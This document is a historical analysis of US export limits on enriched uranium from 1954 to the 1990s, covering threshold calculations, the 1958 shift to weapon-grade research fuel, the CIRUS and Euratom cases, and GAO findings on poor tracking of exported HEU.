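The limit mattered more because inspection had hardly begun. The State Department and AEC reported that, as of February 1957, American officials had not carried out any inspections under the bilateral agreements. They had also not yet shipped a sizeable quantity of enriched uranium to any one country, so the limit had not been tested much either. According to a later progress report, which the National Security Council's executive secretary circulated in mid-1958 (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*), AEC teams had inspected the start-up and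 early operation of six American-built reactors abroad without difficulty. But finding and training enough inspectors for a worldwide system was still a formidable problem, and inspection might yet become a serious political problem.

### The pipeline allowance and its factor of three

The reasoning above is based on a country holding about six kilograms. But when the State Department and AEC totaled US uranium commitments abroad, they calculated that the pipeline provisions tripled the amounts stated in the agreements.

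For a six-kilogram agreement, that means 18 kilograms of contained U-235, or 90 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment. Hafstad thought about 31 kilograms of uranium at that enrichment might be enough for a weapon, so a country that used its full allowance could have held about 2.9 times that amount. The supplier's original reserve of 100 kilograms would have covered sixteen countries at six kilograms each, but only five at 18.

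The factor of three is a planning figure and may not fit research reactors well. The total commitment was about 11,200 kilograms, including 5,000 that Eisenhower had offered to the IAEA, which leaves roughly 6,200 for the bilateral agreements. Even at 18 kilograms each, the 33 research agreements would account for less than 600 kilograms of that. Most of the rest must have been for power reactors, and the officials gave no separate factor for research reactors.

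Whether a research reactor needed three loads depended on how long each load spent inside the core and how long it spent outside. Hafstad's figures for his redesigned Materials Testing Reactor imply that it would have burned about a fifth of its U-235 before refueling. At that rate, a five-megawatt reactor with six kilograms in its core would need a new load about every 190 days. For two more loads to be outside the reactor on average, each would have to spend about 380 days traveling and cooling, which is plausible for fuel that had to cool for months and cross an ocean twice.

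A one-megawatt reactor with the same core would take about 960 days to burn a load. If the fuel still spent 380 days outside the reactor, the country's average holding would rise by only 40 percent, to about 8.4 kilograms. So the factor of three is reasonable for the five-megawatt reactors that several countries were buying, but too high for most smaller ones. The total would still jump at each refueling, when the old and new cores were both on site.

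A defender of the clause could reply that much of the extra material was spent fuel or in transit, and so of little use to a bomb-maker. This argument is partly about quantity, since spent fuel contains less U-235 than fresh fuel and is less enriched, so a weapon would take more of it. The table applies Hafstad's formula to fresh loads and to loads that have burned a fifth of their U-235, which leaves them enriched to 16–17 percent.

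| Fuel | Contained U-235 | Total uranium | Multiple of the 1954 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh load | 6 kg | 30 kg | 0.97 |
| One spent load | 4.8 kg | about 29 kg | about 0.7 |
| Three fresh loads | 18 kg | 90 kg | 2.9 |
| Three spent loads | 14.4 kg | about 87 kg | about 2.0 |

Burning the fuel does not solve the problem. A single spent load falls below the threshold, but three together contain about twice what a weapon would need.

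A better argument is that spent fuel is radioactive, so extracting its uranium requires a chemical plant that workers can operate remotely from behind heavy shielding. According to Ozga, suppliers did not transfer the technology for such plants under the early agreements. A government that suddenly decided to seize its fuel would have found the spent part very hard to use. With several years to prepare, it could have built a small plant of its own, and in the meantime the fuel would have become less radioactive, making it easier to process as well as safer to ship.

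The AEC could stop or recall a fuel shipment only while it was in transit. Once the shipment arrived, the recipient had unirradiated uranium that workers could handle with simple precautions. The fuel still needed chemical treatment to separate the uranium from the aluminum and turn it into metal, but that did not require a shielded plant. A fresh load would normally arrive before the reactor had used up the previous one.

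So the reply is largely right about a quick seizure. At a typical refueling, a country would have had one fresh load on hand, containing up to six kilograms of U-235, and the rest of its stock would have been radioactive, so the amount it could use at short notice was still close to Hafstad's threshold. Over several years, though, it could have drawn on its whole stock, which at the full allowance was enough for two or three weapons. The AEC could have prevented this by waiting for each spent load to come back before it sent another, but then the reactors would have stood idle for months. The drafters accepted the larger stock because they had promised continuous operation.

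### Other suppliers and plutonium

Hafstad's ceiling covered a country's whole stock, but the Israeli agreement limited only uranium that the AEC had transferred. A country could have obtained another six kilograms from another supplier without breaking the clause, and the AEC would not have seen it in its shipping records.

In the first years, this gap was mostly theoretical for Soviet fuel. The State Department and AEC noted that Soviet offers outside the communist bloc were limited to isotopes and training, except in Yugoslavia and Egypt, neither of which had an American research agreement. According to Ozga, the Soviet Union supplied its customers with low-enriched fuel and required them to return it for processing, although it had no formal safeguards beyond a few guarantees.

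British exports were a more practical concern. Ozga writes that Britain set no limit on enrichment and sold natural-uranium power reactors to Italy and Japan without requiring safeguards on the natural uranium. Both countries also had research agreements with the United States, but the six-kilogram limit on their research fuel did little to restrict what they could eventually do with a large British reactor, which would produce a lot of plutonium.

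The American agreements had their own gap on plutonium. Plutonium that formed inside the leased fuel went back to the United States with the fuel. But a reactor's operators can also put ordinary uranium next to the core, where stray neutrons turn some of it into plutonium. Ozga found that the early agreements gave the AEC little or no control over this plutonium, and that American officials recognized the loophole in 1956. Making plutonium this way for a military purpose would have broken Israel's promise not to use American equipment for weapons. But the plutonium would not have counted toward the six kilograms, and the AEC had no figures to check it against.

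The small reactors of the mid-1950s would have produced modest amounts of material. Still, by early 1957 the State Department and AEC had concluded that preventing the diversion of material produced in exported reactors was "equally if not more important" than protecting the exported material itself. They pointed out that the Council's official objective mentioned only the exported material.

### CIRUS, a reactor outside the limit

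On April 28, 1956, Canada agreed to supply India with CIRUS, the natural-uranium reactor that later made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. The agreement was part of the Colombo Plan, an aid program for Asia. According to NonPro Archive's summary, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay the external costs of design and manufacture and train the operators, while India would provide the site, labor and local materials. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes.

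The checks on that promise were weak. According to an account from the National Security Archive, a letter on the fuel provided for up to 100 Canadian fuel elements and special consideration for using Indian ones. Both governments agreed that the Canadian material and any plutonium from it would serve only peaceful purposes. India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year, and Canada could ask for a joint audit. On paper, these checks were not much weaker than those in the Israeli agreement, under which American observers also came only on request. The important difference was that India could keep its spent fuel and extract the plutonium.

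Sources disagree about who supplied the first load. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Canada supplied half of the uranium, and the United States supplied the other half and the heavy water. But the letter mentions only Canadian and Indian fuel elements, and a 1974 American diplomatic cable on the origin of the test material mentions only American heavy water. India probably supplied the half that Carnegie attributes to the United States.

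CIRUS started up in 1960 and ran until 2010. A natural-uranium reactor makes a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so CIRUS could make more than 30 grams a day at its full power of 40 megawatts. That is over 50 times Hafstad's figure for the Materials Testing Reactor on 20 percent fuel. In a year, CIRUS could make several kilograms, enough for at least one weapon.

American officials tried to rely on the peaceful-use promise. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a cable from May 18, 1974, the day of India's test, reviewed the record. India had accepted the heavy water for research into and use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes. In 1970 the United States had warned the Indian government that it would not regard an explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful, whatever its intended use. The Indian government disagreed and called the 1974 test a peaceful nuclear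 explosion.

By 1970 Washington had little leverage over India. CIRUS needed no regular resupply of heavy water, which a reactor does not consume as it does fuel, and Indian engineers could make the natural-uranium fuel elements themselves. The AEC could have stopped a reactor in Turkey or Israel by withholding enriched uranium, but it had no comparable hold on CIRUS. Canada did end its nuclear cooperation with India, but only after the test.

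## 1956 to 1959: exceptions, then weapon-grade fuel

On February 22, 1956, two months before Canada agreed to supply CIRUS, Eisenhower made 40,000 kilograms of U-235 available for civilian use, half of it in the United States and half abroad (Atomic Energy Commission, 1956). The 20,000 kilograms for other countries came on top of 200 kilograms that the government had already set aside, which was double the original reserve. The following year, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Announcing Determination Making Additional Uranium 235 Available* (1957) raised the foreign share to 50,000 kilograms, 500 times what Hafstad had recommended in 1954.

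Most of this uranium was for power stations, which need far more fuel than research reactors. Hafstad considered uranium at 10 percent or less safe in any amount, so a large total did not in itself contradict his reasoning. At 3 percent enrichment, 500 kilograms of U-235 is contained in nearly 17 tons of uranium, and no quantity of that uranium will explode. At 20 percent, the same 500 kilograms is about 81 times his ceiling for a country. The new power agreements generally allowed enrichment up to 20 percent, so one could tell little about the risk from an agreement's total without knowing what fuel the country was ordering.

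### The exceptions of 1956

The United States began to relax the six-kilogram limit within months. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, by the end of June 1956 negotiators had amended the research agreements with Denmark and West Germany to increase the amounts of U-235, and both amendments were before Congress. West Germany's first two reactors alone would need roughly 8 to 12 kilograms at typical loadings.

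In September 1956 John Trevithick, who worked on international agreements at the AEC, told the agency's medical and biological advisers about exceptions to the enrichment ceiling. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes, 57th Meeting of AEC Advisory Committee on Biology and Medicine* (1956), research agreements could now include limited amounts of highly enriched U-235, plutonium and uranium-233, another isotope that can sustain a chain reaction.

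In practice this meant gram quantities. A typical use was the fission counter, which detects neutrons with a thin layer of uranium, and the AEC's shipments for these counters in 1958 and 1959 each contained less than 10 grams. The threshold for a weapon under Hafstad's formula is a little over 2 kilograms of U-235 at 90 percent enrichment, so a country would have needed more than 200 of these shipments to reach it.

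The power agreements contained a much larger exception. Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands could each receive up to 500 kilograms of U-235 over ten years, and up to 6 kilograms of that could be enriched to 90 percent for a materials testing reactor like the one in Idaho. Belgium could have 8 kilograms at 90 percent. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's minutes, the extra 2 kilograms were for political reasons, apparently to demonstrate Belgium's "preferred position". That position probably owed much to the Belgian Congo, an important source of uranium for the American program. France accepted a compromise between a research and a power agreement, with a limit of 40 kilograms.

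The 6-kilogram figure had appeared in the research agreements, where it applied to uranium enriched to 20 percent. At 90 percent, it was nearly three times Hafstad's threshold. Whoever drafted the exception seems to have kept the old figure without redoing the calculation, if there had been one.

Officials had also begun to describe the enrichment ceiling differently. In early 1957 they assured the National Security Council that uranium for foreign countries was not of "weapons quality" because it was enriched to no more than 20 percent, except for gram quantities for research and limited amounts for materials testing reactors. Hafstad's recommendations had described uranium this way only up to 10 percent enrichment, and relied on the quantity limit above that. Once officials regarded all uranium up to 20 percent as unsuitable for weapons, they had little reason to defend a limit on how much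 a country held.

### The decision of March 1958

In March 1958 the AEC turned the exceptions into a general policy, which it announced in April. It would supply uranium enriched up to 90 percent, the usual threshold for weapon-grade, for research and materials testing reactors. No core could contain more than 8 kilograms of U-235, and the recipient had to accept the same comprehensive safeguards as in power agreements.

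The progress report that Lay circulated in mid-1958 gives the reasons. The AEC wanted more flexibility to help countries that hoped to improve their training and development programs with more efficient and economical reactors. American manufacturers had also had considerable difficulty making sound fuel elements at 20 percent enrichment.

Hafstad had expected the denser fuel material needed at 20 percent enrichment to require only minor testing, but manufacturers had trouble making it. At 90 percent, they could go back to the dilute aluminum alloy they already used in domestic fuel.

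It also reduced the amount of U-235 that a reactor needed. By Hafstad's estimates, a reactor that needed 6 kilograms at 20 percent enrichment would need about 5 at 90 percent. The country would hold somewhat less U-235, but in a form much better suited to a weapon.

None of this explains why the AEC chose 8 kilograms. Even the 30-megawatt Idaho reactor had only 4.6 kilograms in its core, so the new limit would have excluded few of the research reactors foreign customers were likely to order. The AEC had also conceded 8 kilograms to Belgium in 1956 and may have later extended that allowance to everyone, though this is a guess from the matching numbers.

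Denmark was expected to be the first customer. At the end of June 1958, officials were negotiating an amendment that would let its DR-2 reactor use fuel enriched to 90 percent. The AEC leased Denmark 4.495 kilograms of U-235 at that enrichment on November 21 and another 1.683 kilograms on December 3, according to the shipping list in the progress report Lay circulated in 1959. DR-2 started up in 1958, so it apparently ran on highly enriched fuel from the beginning.

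The new rule also appeared that November in a treaty between the United States and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which had just begun work as the joint nuclear organization of Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958) kept a 20 percent ceiling for power reactor fuel. It let the AEC supply uranium enriched up to 90 percent for research and testing reactors that could each operate with no more than 8 kilograms of U-235. It also permitted highly enriched material for research, with no separate limit on the amount.

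### Comparing 6 kilograms at 20 percent with 8 at 90

Hafstad's formula shows how much the decision changed. At 90 percent enrichment, C is 0.90 and C^1.7 is about 0.836, so the threshold is 2 divided by 0.836, or 2.39 kilograms of uranium, which contains 2.15 kilograms of U-235. At 20 percent, the threshold is about 6.2 kilograms of U-235.

| Holding | Contained U-235 | Total uranium | Multiple of the 1954 threshold |
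|---|---|---|---|
| Country limit of 1955, at 20% | 6 kg | 30 kg | 0.97 |
| Exception for Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands, at 90% | 6 kg | 6.7 kg | 2.8 |
| Fuel leased to Denmark in late 1958, at 90% | 6.2 kg | 6.9 kg | 2.9 |
| Core limit of 1958, at 90% | 8 kg | 8.9 kg | 3.7 |

A core at the new limit contained only a third more U-235 than the old country limit allowed, and less than a third as much uranium in total. By the formula, it was nearly four times as useful to a bomb-maker.

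By the standard that Hafstad, the AEC's reactor director, proposed in 1954, the core limit offered no protection. But his formula gives a minimum, and a country without experienced designers would probably have needed more material. Scientific American reported in April 1956 that Eisenhower's 40,000 kilograms equaled the explosive charge of about 3,000 atomic bombs, or about 13 kilograms each. The IAEA's present figure for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms. By either of those measures, a single 8-kilogram core was not enough for a bomb, so the limit still offered some protection.

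Spent fuel also became more of a concern. A single spent load at 20 percent enrichment was below Hafstad's threshold. A load that started with 8 kilograms of U-235 at 90 percent enrichment would still contain 6.4 kilograms after a fifth had burned, nearly three times the threshold, and its enrichment would still be well above 80 percent. Its radioactivity would protect it for a time, but it would largely lack the dilution that made spent low-enriched fuel less useful.

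### A limit for each core

The 1955 clause limited what a country held, so a second reactor had to share the same six kilograms. Under the 1958 policy, the AEC restricted the design of the reactor instead of the size of the national stock, so each new reactor came with its own allowance. A country with three reactors could have up to 24 kilograms in their cores, about 11 times Hafstad's threshold, not counting fresh fuel in storage or spent fuel in the cooling ponds.

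Between January and June 1959, the AEC sent Canada 10.9 kilograms of U-235 at 90 percent enrichment. Of this, 5.9 kilograms went to McMaster University's reactor, which kept it within the 8-kilogram core limit, and the rest was for research. The total was about five times the 1954 threshold. The United States had little reason to worry about Canada, a wartime partner in the bomb project, but the 8-kilogram rule alone would not have prevented a less trusted country from accumulating as much.

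Preventing misuse therefore depended more on inspection and on the recipient's promises. The comprehensive safeguards had advantages over those in the research agreements. Euratom's agreement, for instance, explicitly extended the promise of peaceful use to material produced in the reactors, which the early agreements had not done.

But Euratom would run the inspections itself. The two sides would consult and exchange visits, and the cooperation would continue only as long as both were satisfied with the system. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, thought his agency should carry out the inspections. According to the 1958 progress report circulated by Lay, the AEC and the State Department considered IAEA inspection politically infeasible for the time being and trusted the European governments as close allies. They also expected complaints from other countries that had accepted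 different terms.

The AEC also gave up some of its control as owner and processor of the fuel. The Euratom agreement provided for sale instead of a lease like Israel's, and uranium that the AEC recovered from spent fuel would normally return to Europe. Between November 1958 and June 1959, the AEC shipped abroad roughly 25 kilograms of U-235 in uranium enriched to 90 percent. It sold slightly more than half and leased the rest.

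Inspection was still at an early stage when these shipments began. The AEC had been studying tamper-proof instruments so that it would need fewer inspectors. By mid-1959 it had general procedures for reactors of up to 100 megawatts and was carrying out inspections. The 1959 progress report from Lay predicted that facilities opening in the next year or two would probably need no more than periodic visits and audits. The IAEA's board first formally discussed safeguards that June and postponed any decision after the Indian governor led the opposition.

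Periodic visits had been adequate for a country with only 6 kilograms at 20 percent enrichment. A fresh core at 90 percent left inspectors much less time, because the uranium was already near weapon-grade and, by Hafstad's estimate, there was more than enough of it for a weapon. An audit several months later might show that the fuel was missing, but too late to prevent its use.

### Larger totals and small shipments

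The totals in the agreements grew at the same time. Japan's new 1958 agreement provided 2,700 kilograms of U-235 over ten years for several research reactors, three experimental power reactors and one full-scale power reactor. Sweden negotiated an increase to 200 kilograms, and Brazil asked for an increase from 6 kilograms to 12.

The two governments based these figures on lists of planned reactors, whereas in 1955 a country had to fit its reactors to the limit. Japan had originally requested 7,000 kilograms, partly for two nuclear-powered tankers, but the Americans left out projects that were not firm enough, as Lay's 1958 report explains.

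Comparing Japan's 2,700 kilograms with the old limit of 6 exaggerates the change, though, because the two were counted differently. The 1955 clause counted only uranium in the country's custody, so U-235 that a reactor had burned no longer counted. Japan's total was a net amount. In the Euratom agreement, which had a net total of 30,000 kilograms, "net" meant everything sold minus the U-235 in uranium that the buyer returned or transferred with American approval. Burned U-235 cannot be returned, so it counts against the total permanently.

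Sweden was building a 30-megawatt research and testing reactor. At about 1.25 grams of U-235 per megawatt-day, it would burn around 11 kilograms in a year of 300 operating days. If Sweden's 200 kilograms was also a net amount, the reactor could have consumed more than half of it within ten years. The increase still loosened the limit, but it did not mean that Sweden expected to have 200 kilograms in storage.

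In December 1958 the AEC leased Brazil 5.729 kilograms at 20 percent enrichment for its São Paulo reactor. Two such loads total about 11.5 kilograms, so Brazil may have asked for 12 to leave room for a second. Twelve kilograms at 20 percent is about 1.9 times Hafstad's threshold, roughly half the multiple for one core at the 1958 limit.

By June 30, 1959, the United States had distributed only 286 kilograms of U-235 abroad, or 0.6 percent of the 50,000 that Eisenhower had made available. The shipping list that Lay circulated starts in mid-September 1958 and accounts for about 139 of those kilograms. Of that amount, about 74 kilograms were in uranium enriched to 3.5 percent or less, nearly all of it for one French experiment. About 40 kilograms were in uranium enriched to 20 percent, and 25 were in uranium enriched to 90 percent, which went to Denmark, Australia, Canada and Belgium.

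France alone received about 91 kilograms at all enrichments, more than twice the 40-kilogram limit in its 1956 agreement, so negotiators had presumably raised it. This included 18.6 kilograms at 20 percent enrichment for several research reactors, about three times Hafstad's limit per country.

### Did the United States abandon the limits in 1958?

Documents from the time show that the United States relaxed its fuel limits more gradually than Brown and Glaser describe. They write that it abandoned the 20 percent principle altogether in 1958 and quickly abandoned the mass limit. But four countries already had permission for kilogram quantities at 90 percent in 1956, and the AEC presented its 1958 decision as an easing of existing conditions for fuel above 20 percent. The 20 percent ceiling also survived for power reactors, as the Euratom agreement shows.

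Quantity limits also remained, in altered form. The AEC capped each highly enriched core, and the agreements still set total limits. A country that had not negotiated an amendment remained under its original clause. By mid-1959, 31 research agreements were in force, although according to Lay's progress report the trend was to amend them for larger amounts and higher enrichment or to replace them with power agreements.

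However, Brown and Glaser are right on the main point that neither the core limit nor the negotiated totals kept a country's stock below the amount needed for one crude weapon, the ceiling Hafstad had wanted. The fuel for Denmark's reactor alone exceeded that amount, and exports grew far larger in the 1960s.

### Caps on natural uranium

In May 1958, two months after relaxing the rules for enriched fuel, the AEC allowed American producers to sell natural uranium ore and concentrates privately, at home and abroad, under license. It also set new quantity limits on the exports. If a country had no agreement containing adequate safeguards, American sellers could supply it with no more than 1,000 kilograms in total, and no more than 100 kilograms to any one buyer. Both limits were cumulative, so a buyer could not use up 100 kilograms and order more.

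The stated purpose was to let foreign users keep buying small quantities for basic research, medicine and industry. The danger was that natural uranium could be used to make plutonium, but this required a reactor with a large load of fuel. In the IAEA's first supply project, Canada donated three tons of natural uranium for a 10-megawatt Japanese research reactor. A country that bought its full 1,000 kilograms from American sellers would have had a third of that amount.

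The limit served the purpose Hafstad had intended for his ceiling on enriched uranium by keeping a country without adequate inspection below the amount it would need. A government that accepted safeguards could buy more.

The American limit was weakened by a worldwide surplus of natural uranium, which by 1959, Lay's report acknowledged, was making it increasingly difficult for suppliers to agree on safeguards. All the major producers outside the communist bloc except France had indicated that they would agree to common safeguards, but only if all the others did. Until then, a buyer that reached the American limit could try another supplier.

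## 1960 to 1977: exports grow and records prove incomplete

By mid-1959 the United States had exported about 25 kilograms of U-235 in uranium enriched to 90 percent. In 1967 alone, according to Brown and Glaser, it exported almost 2.7 tons of highly enriched uranium for research and test reactors. At the usual 93 percent enrichment, that contained about 2,500 kilograms of U-235, a hundred times the earlier total. By 1978 the exports had reached almost 18 tons.

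The figures by country come from Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). GAO's *Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982) lists HEU exports containing 16,303 kilograms of U-235, shipped to 43 countries since 1954. This is lower than Brown and Glaser's total, probably because GAO counted only the U-235. At 93 percent enrichment, that much U-235 corresponds to about 17,500 kilograms of uranium.

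West Germany, France, Britain, Canada and Japan received 94 percent of it. West Germany alone received 6,207 kilograms, while nine countries received less than 50 grams each. Much of this fuel went to special-purpose reactors rather than ordinary university reactors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *GAO report on U.S. ability to account for its nuclear material overseas*, a summary of later official figures, puts over 10,000 kilograms of American HEU in the fuel of special-purpose reactors in Germany, France and Japan.

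The formula Hafstad proposed in 1954 allowed a country to hold about 2.1 kilograms of U-235 at 93 percent enrichment. About 30 of the 43 countries received more than that over the years, and 12 received more than 25 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity. These totals include some uranium that later burned up in reactors or went back to the United States.

### Why operators switched to weapon-grade fuel

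Brown and Glaser write that most existing reactors running on 20 percent fuel converted to HEU. GAO attributes this to users wanting higher specific power, meaning more power from each kilogram of fuel.

An operator who switched to higher enrichment could put more U-235 into plates of the same size, which made the core last longer, or run a smaller core with a higher neutron flux. After the 1958 decision, an operator whose government had accepted comprehensive safeguards had little reason to stay at 20 percent.

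### Ceilings that rose with demand

The agreements still limited quantities, but negotiators now based the limits on expected orders. An amendment to the British agreement, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO 1965), counted supplies as a net amount, as the Euratom treaty did, so U-235 that reactors burned still counted toward the limit. The AEC could supply fuel above 20 percent enrichment whenever it saw a technical or economic justification.

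According to GAO, most agreements by 1978 set a ceiling on the total quantity, and some also required a justification for anything enriched above 20 percent. GAO does not list a limit per core among the common provisions, so the 8-kilogram rule of 1958 was apparently no longer standard treaty language, though it may have survived in some agreements or as an internal policy.

Euratom's ceiling shows how little these totals restricted anyone. It began at 30,000 kilograms of U-235 in 1958 and had reached 215,000 by the time of a congressional hearing in 1973 or 1974, when officials wanted another 368,000. Nearly all of the uranium was for power stations.

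Congress then began to state the ceiling as generating capacity. In February 1975 Abraham Friedman, an official of the agency that had just taken over the AEC's export work, asked a congressional subcommittee for another increase. His testimony is in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Proposals for International Cooperation in Nuclear Energy* (1975). The ceiling then allowed the United States to supply fuel for European power stations with a combined capacity of 35,000 megawatts, but stations that would need their first fuel before July 1982 already totaled 42,820 megawatts. American officials had signed or offered contracts for the excess, with a clause canceling them if Congress refused the increase. The proposed ceiling of 55,000 megawatts would cover every station expected to need American fuel before July 1984.

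A separate Euratom allowance of 25,000 kilograms of U-235 covered research reactors and all other uses except power. GAO's table shows that about 13,500 kilograms of U-235 in HEU went to Euratom's member countries by 1981, including those that joined later. Even if all of it had counted against the allowance, nearly half would have been left.

The small agreements loosened too. Brazil, which had asked for 12 kilograms, got 15, still at 20 percent enrichment.

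So the ceilings rarely, if ever, stopped a shipment of research fuel. Their main effect was to send officials back to Congress when orders approached a ceiling. Congress then had 60 days to review the change and could ask difficult questions. In 1980 Congress gave up this review for low-enriched uranium by lifting the ceilings for countries that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

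In practice, a small country's supply was limited by how much its reactor used. The Department of Energy (DOE), which took over the export program in 1977, told GAO that the smaller recipients had received HEU almost entirely as finished fuel elements, and only as they needed them. From the late 1970s, officials also checked each request for 5 kilograms or more against the reactor's stock and planned operation, and sometimes reduced or postponed the shipment.

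### Israel, South Africa and Iran

The table applies Hafstad's formula, at 93 percent enrichment, to GAO's totals for three of the smaller recipients, which later caused proliferation concerns.

| Country | U-235 shipped in HEU, 1954 to 1981 | Multiple of the 1954 threshold | Multiple of the IAEA's significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 17.0 kg | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| South Africa | 30.2 kg | 14.4 | 1.2 |
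| Iran | 5.2 kg | 2.5 | 0.2 |

Israel's 1955 agreement had the standard limits of six kilograms and 20 percent enrichment. The United States and Israel raised the enrichment limit to 90 percent before Israel's reactor at Nahal Soreq, near Tel Aviv, started up in 1960, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. to Give Israel Enriched Uranium for Atom Reactor; Pact Signed*. Friedman told the subcommittee in 1975 that a reactor of this type typically held about six kilograms of fuel enriched to 90 to 93 percent. That amount matched the original quantity limit, but at the higher enrichment it was nearly three times Hafstad's threshold.

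Other protections from 1955 had also weakened. Israel had bought the leased fuel in 1973, so the United States no longer owned it. The agreement had required Israel to send back used elements, but in 1975 spent fuel was stored in Israel, and the subcommittee's chairman suggested looking into its return. But the IAEA had been responsible for inspecting the reactor under a 1966 agreement, and the United States could inspect it if the IAEA was unable to.

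Friedman stressed that the reactor made little plutonium. Running around the clock, it would produce about 2.5 grams a year, so making the roughly 5,000 grams needed for a weapon would take 2,000 years. Representative John Anderson pointed out that a government that wanted a weapon would use the highly enriched uranium instead. Friedman agreed, but thought Israel might look first to its other reactor, which France had supplied without safeguards. That reactor, like CIRUS, made plutonium from natural uranium, so no limit on enriched fuel would have affected either one.

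The two governments also exchanged notes confirming that Israel could not use American material in any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. This ruled out the argument India had made nine months earlier that its test was a peaceful explosion.

Friedman described the spent fuel as essentially self-protecting because it was so radioactive. But according to GAO, officials of the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought in 1978 that a country with large hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control) could recover enough uranium from spent HEU fuel for one or more weapons a year.

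The supplier's strongest sanction was to cut off fuel, and the United States did this to South Africa's SAFARI-1 reactor in the mid-1970s because of apartheid and the country's refusal to accept inspection of all its nuclear plants. The reactor, which started up near Pretoria in 1965, depended on regular deliveries. At its full power of 20 megawatts, it would burn about 7.5 kilograms of U-235 in a year of 300 operating days. After the cutoff, the operators ran it at reduced power to make the remaining fuel last.

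The cutoff affected the reactor but did not change the government's policy. South Africa had been building its own enrichment plant since the early 1970s. That plant later supplied fuel for SAFARI-1 and uranium for six nuclear weapons, which the government dismantled before it joined the NPT in 1991. Some American officials had hoped that a reliable supply of HEU would persuade countries not to build such plants. South Africa began building its plant while American fuel was still arriving, so the cutoff cannot have been the original reason for the plant.

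The United States could withhold new deliveries more easily than it could recover material it had already supplied. At the 1975 hearing, Friedman said that if a country broke its agreement and expelled the inspectors, the United States could withdraw the material. Anderson replied, "If they would give it to us." Officials told GAO in 2011 that the United States had never used its right to demand material back.

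The United States also supplied Iran's 5-megawatt research reactor in Tehran, which started up in 1967 on weapon-grade fuel. GAO lists 5.2 kilograms, roughly one core. American deliveries did not resume after the 1979 revolution.

### What the records showed in 1982

In 1981 Senator Gary Hart asked GAO to find out whether the government knew where its exported HEU was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the exports, and Hart quoted one of its members, Victor Gilinsky, as saying that "nobody keeps track of this material in a serious way".

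GAO largely agreed with him. The government had set up a central computer system in 1968, but clerks had entered earlier exports only as a summary total. Many of the original documents were loose sheets with little information, and some were missing. The system recorded each shipment's first destination, but often not the uranium's current location or whether a reactor had used it. Euratom countries could move American fuel among themselves without telling the US government.

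Bookkeeping became harder when the leasing program ended in 1974, because staff stopped adjusting the central system for burned uranium. DOE's records showed that only about 7 percent of the exported HEU had come back as spent fuel. Officials blamed the low return rate on shipping costs and DOE's minimum charge for accepting spent fuel.

GAO tried to reconcile the records with other sources and found contradictions that DOE could not explain. The system showed about 13,000 kilograms of HEU in countries without nuclear weapons, after subtracting returns. The IAEA said it was safeguarding only about 11,000 kilograms there, although its total covered all suppliers and should have been larger. The system also listed 246 recipient accounts in these countries, but the IAEA safeguarded only 175 research reactors and a few fuel factories.

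The gap of 2,000 kilograms is equivalent to about 75 significant quantities, but fuel use could account for much of it. The system did not subtract U-235 that reactors had burned, which could be as much as half of a fuel element's content over its life. The 13,000-kilogram figure may also be wrong. GAO's country table comes from the same system, and without Britain and France it adds up to only about 9,600 kilograms of U-235, or 10,300 kilograms of uranium at 93 percent. Transfers from Britain and France to their neighbors might explain the higher figure, but the records were not enough to confirm this.

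Staff at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which received spent fuel, reviewed more than 2,000 transactions because the plant's totals differed from the central system's. They found clerical errors: omitted shipments, other materials listed as HEU, and shippers' estimates that nobody had replaced with measurements.

Inspections did not make up for the incomplete records. In 1981 the IAEA was carrying out only about half of its planned routine inspections because it lacked staff. In 1980 its inspectors had not visited some sites with more than 25 kilograms of unirradiated HEU, although a country could turn such material into weapon components in as little as 7 to 10 days.

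DOE replied that GAO was faulting the system for not tracking fuel inside each country, which had never been its task. The system recorded exports, imports and transfers between countries. DOE said that tracking fuel within them would require new reports that many governments would resent, and that it relied on the IAEA and Euratom to detect diversion. It also pointed out that all but about 300 kilograms of the exported HEU had gone to nine countries that it did not consider proliferation risks, and that few of the 25 smaller recipients of the rest had enough for a weapon. The State Department added that most of the HEU abroad was in irradiated fuel.

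The figures support DOE on where the uranium went. But Hafstad's ceiling was supposed to apply to every country, friendly or not, and by 1982 the government was relying instead on its judgment of which countries it could trust with tons of weapon-grade uranium.

### The 1993 count and later inventories

Congress tried again in 1992, when it ordered the NRC to report within 90 days on where all the exported HEU was and how its recipients had used it. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the NRC and other agencies had verified the location of 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms, or less than 7 percent.

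GAO describes the 17,500 kilograms in one place as the amount exported and in another as the amount still abroad. The first description is more plausible because it matches the shipment records and because some of the uranium had certainly been burned in reactors or returned.

In this count, "verified" meant that an American estimate agreed with the foreign holder's figure. The two agreed in 22 cases and disagreed in 6, and in 8 cases the partner did not answer in time. The NRC said a full reconciliation could take several more months and would be possible only if Euratom agreed to take part. Since about four-fifths of the HEU had gone to countries that were Euratom members by 1981, Euratom's absence could account for most of the unverified amount.

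The other 16,340 kilograms were therefore unverified, but not necessarily missing. The uranium could have been in a reactor or storage pool whose owner had not replied, or a reactor could have burned it years before. Matching figures did not prove that the uranium was there either, because the agencies were comparing records, not inspecting fuel.

More seriously, GAO found no sign that the agencies had resolved the six mismatches or updated the report in the following 18 years. During that period, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994) warned that a new tracking system would have the same weakness as the old one, because the agreements did not require other countries to supply the necessary data.

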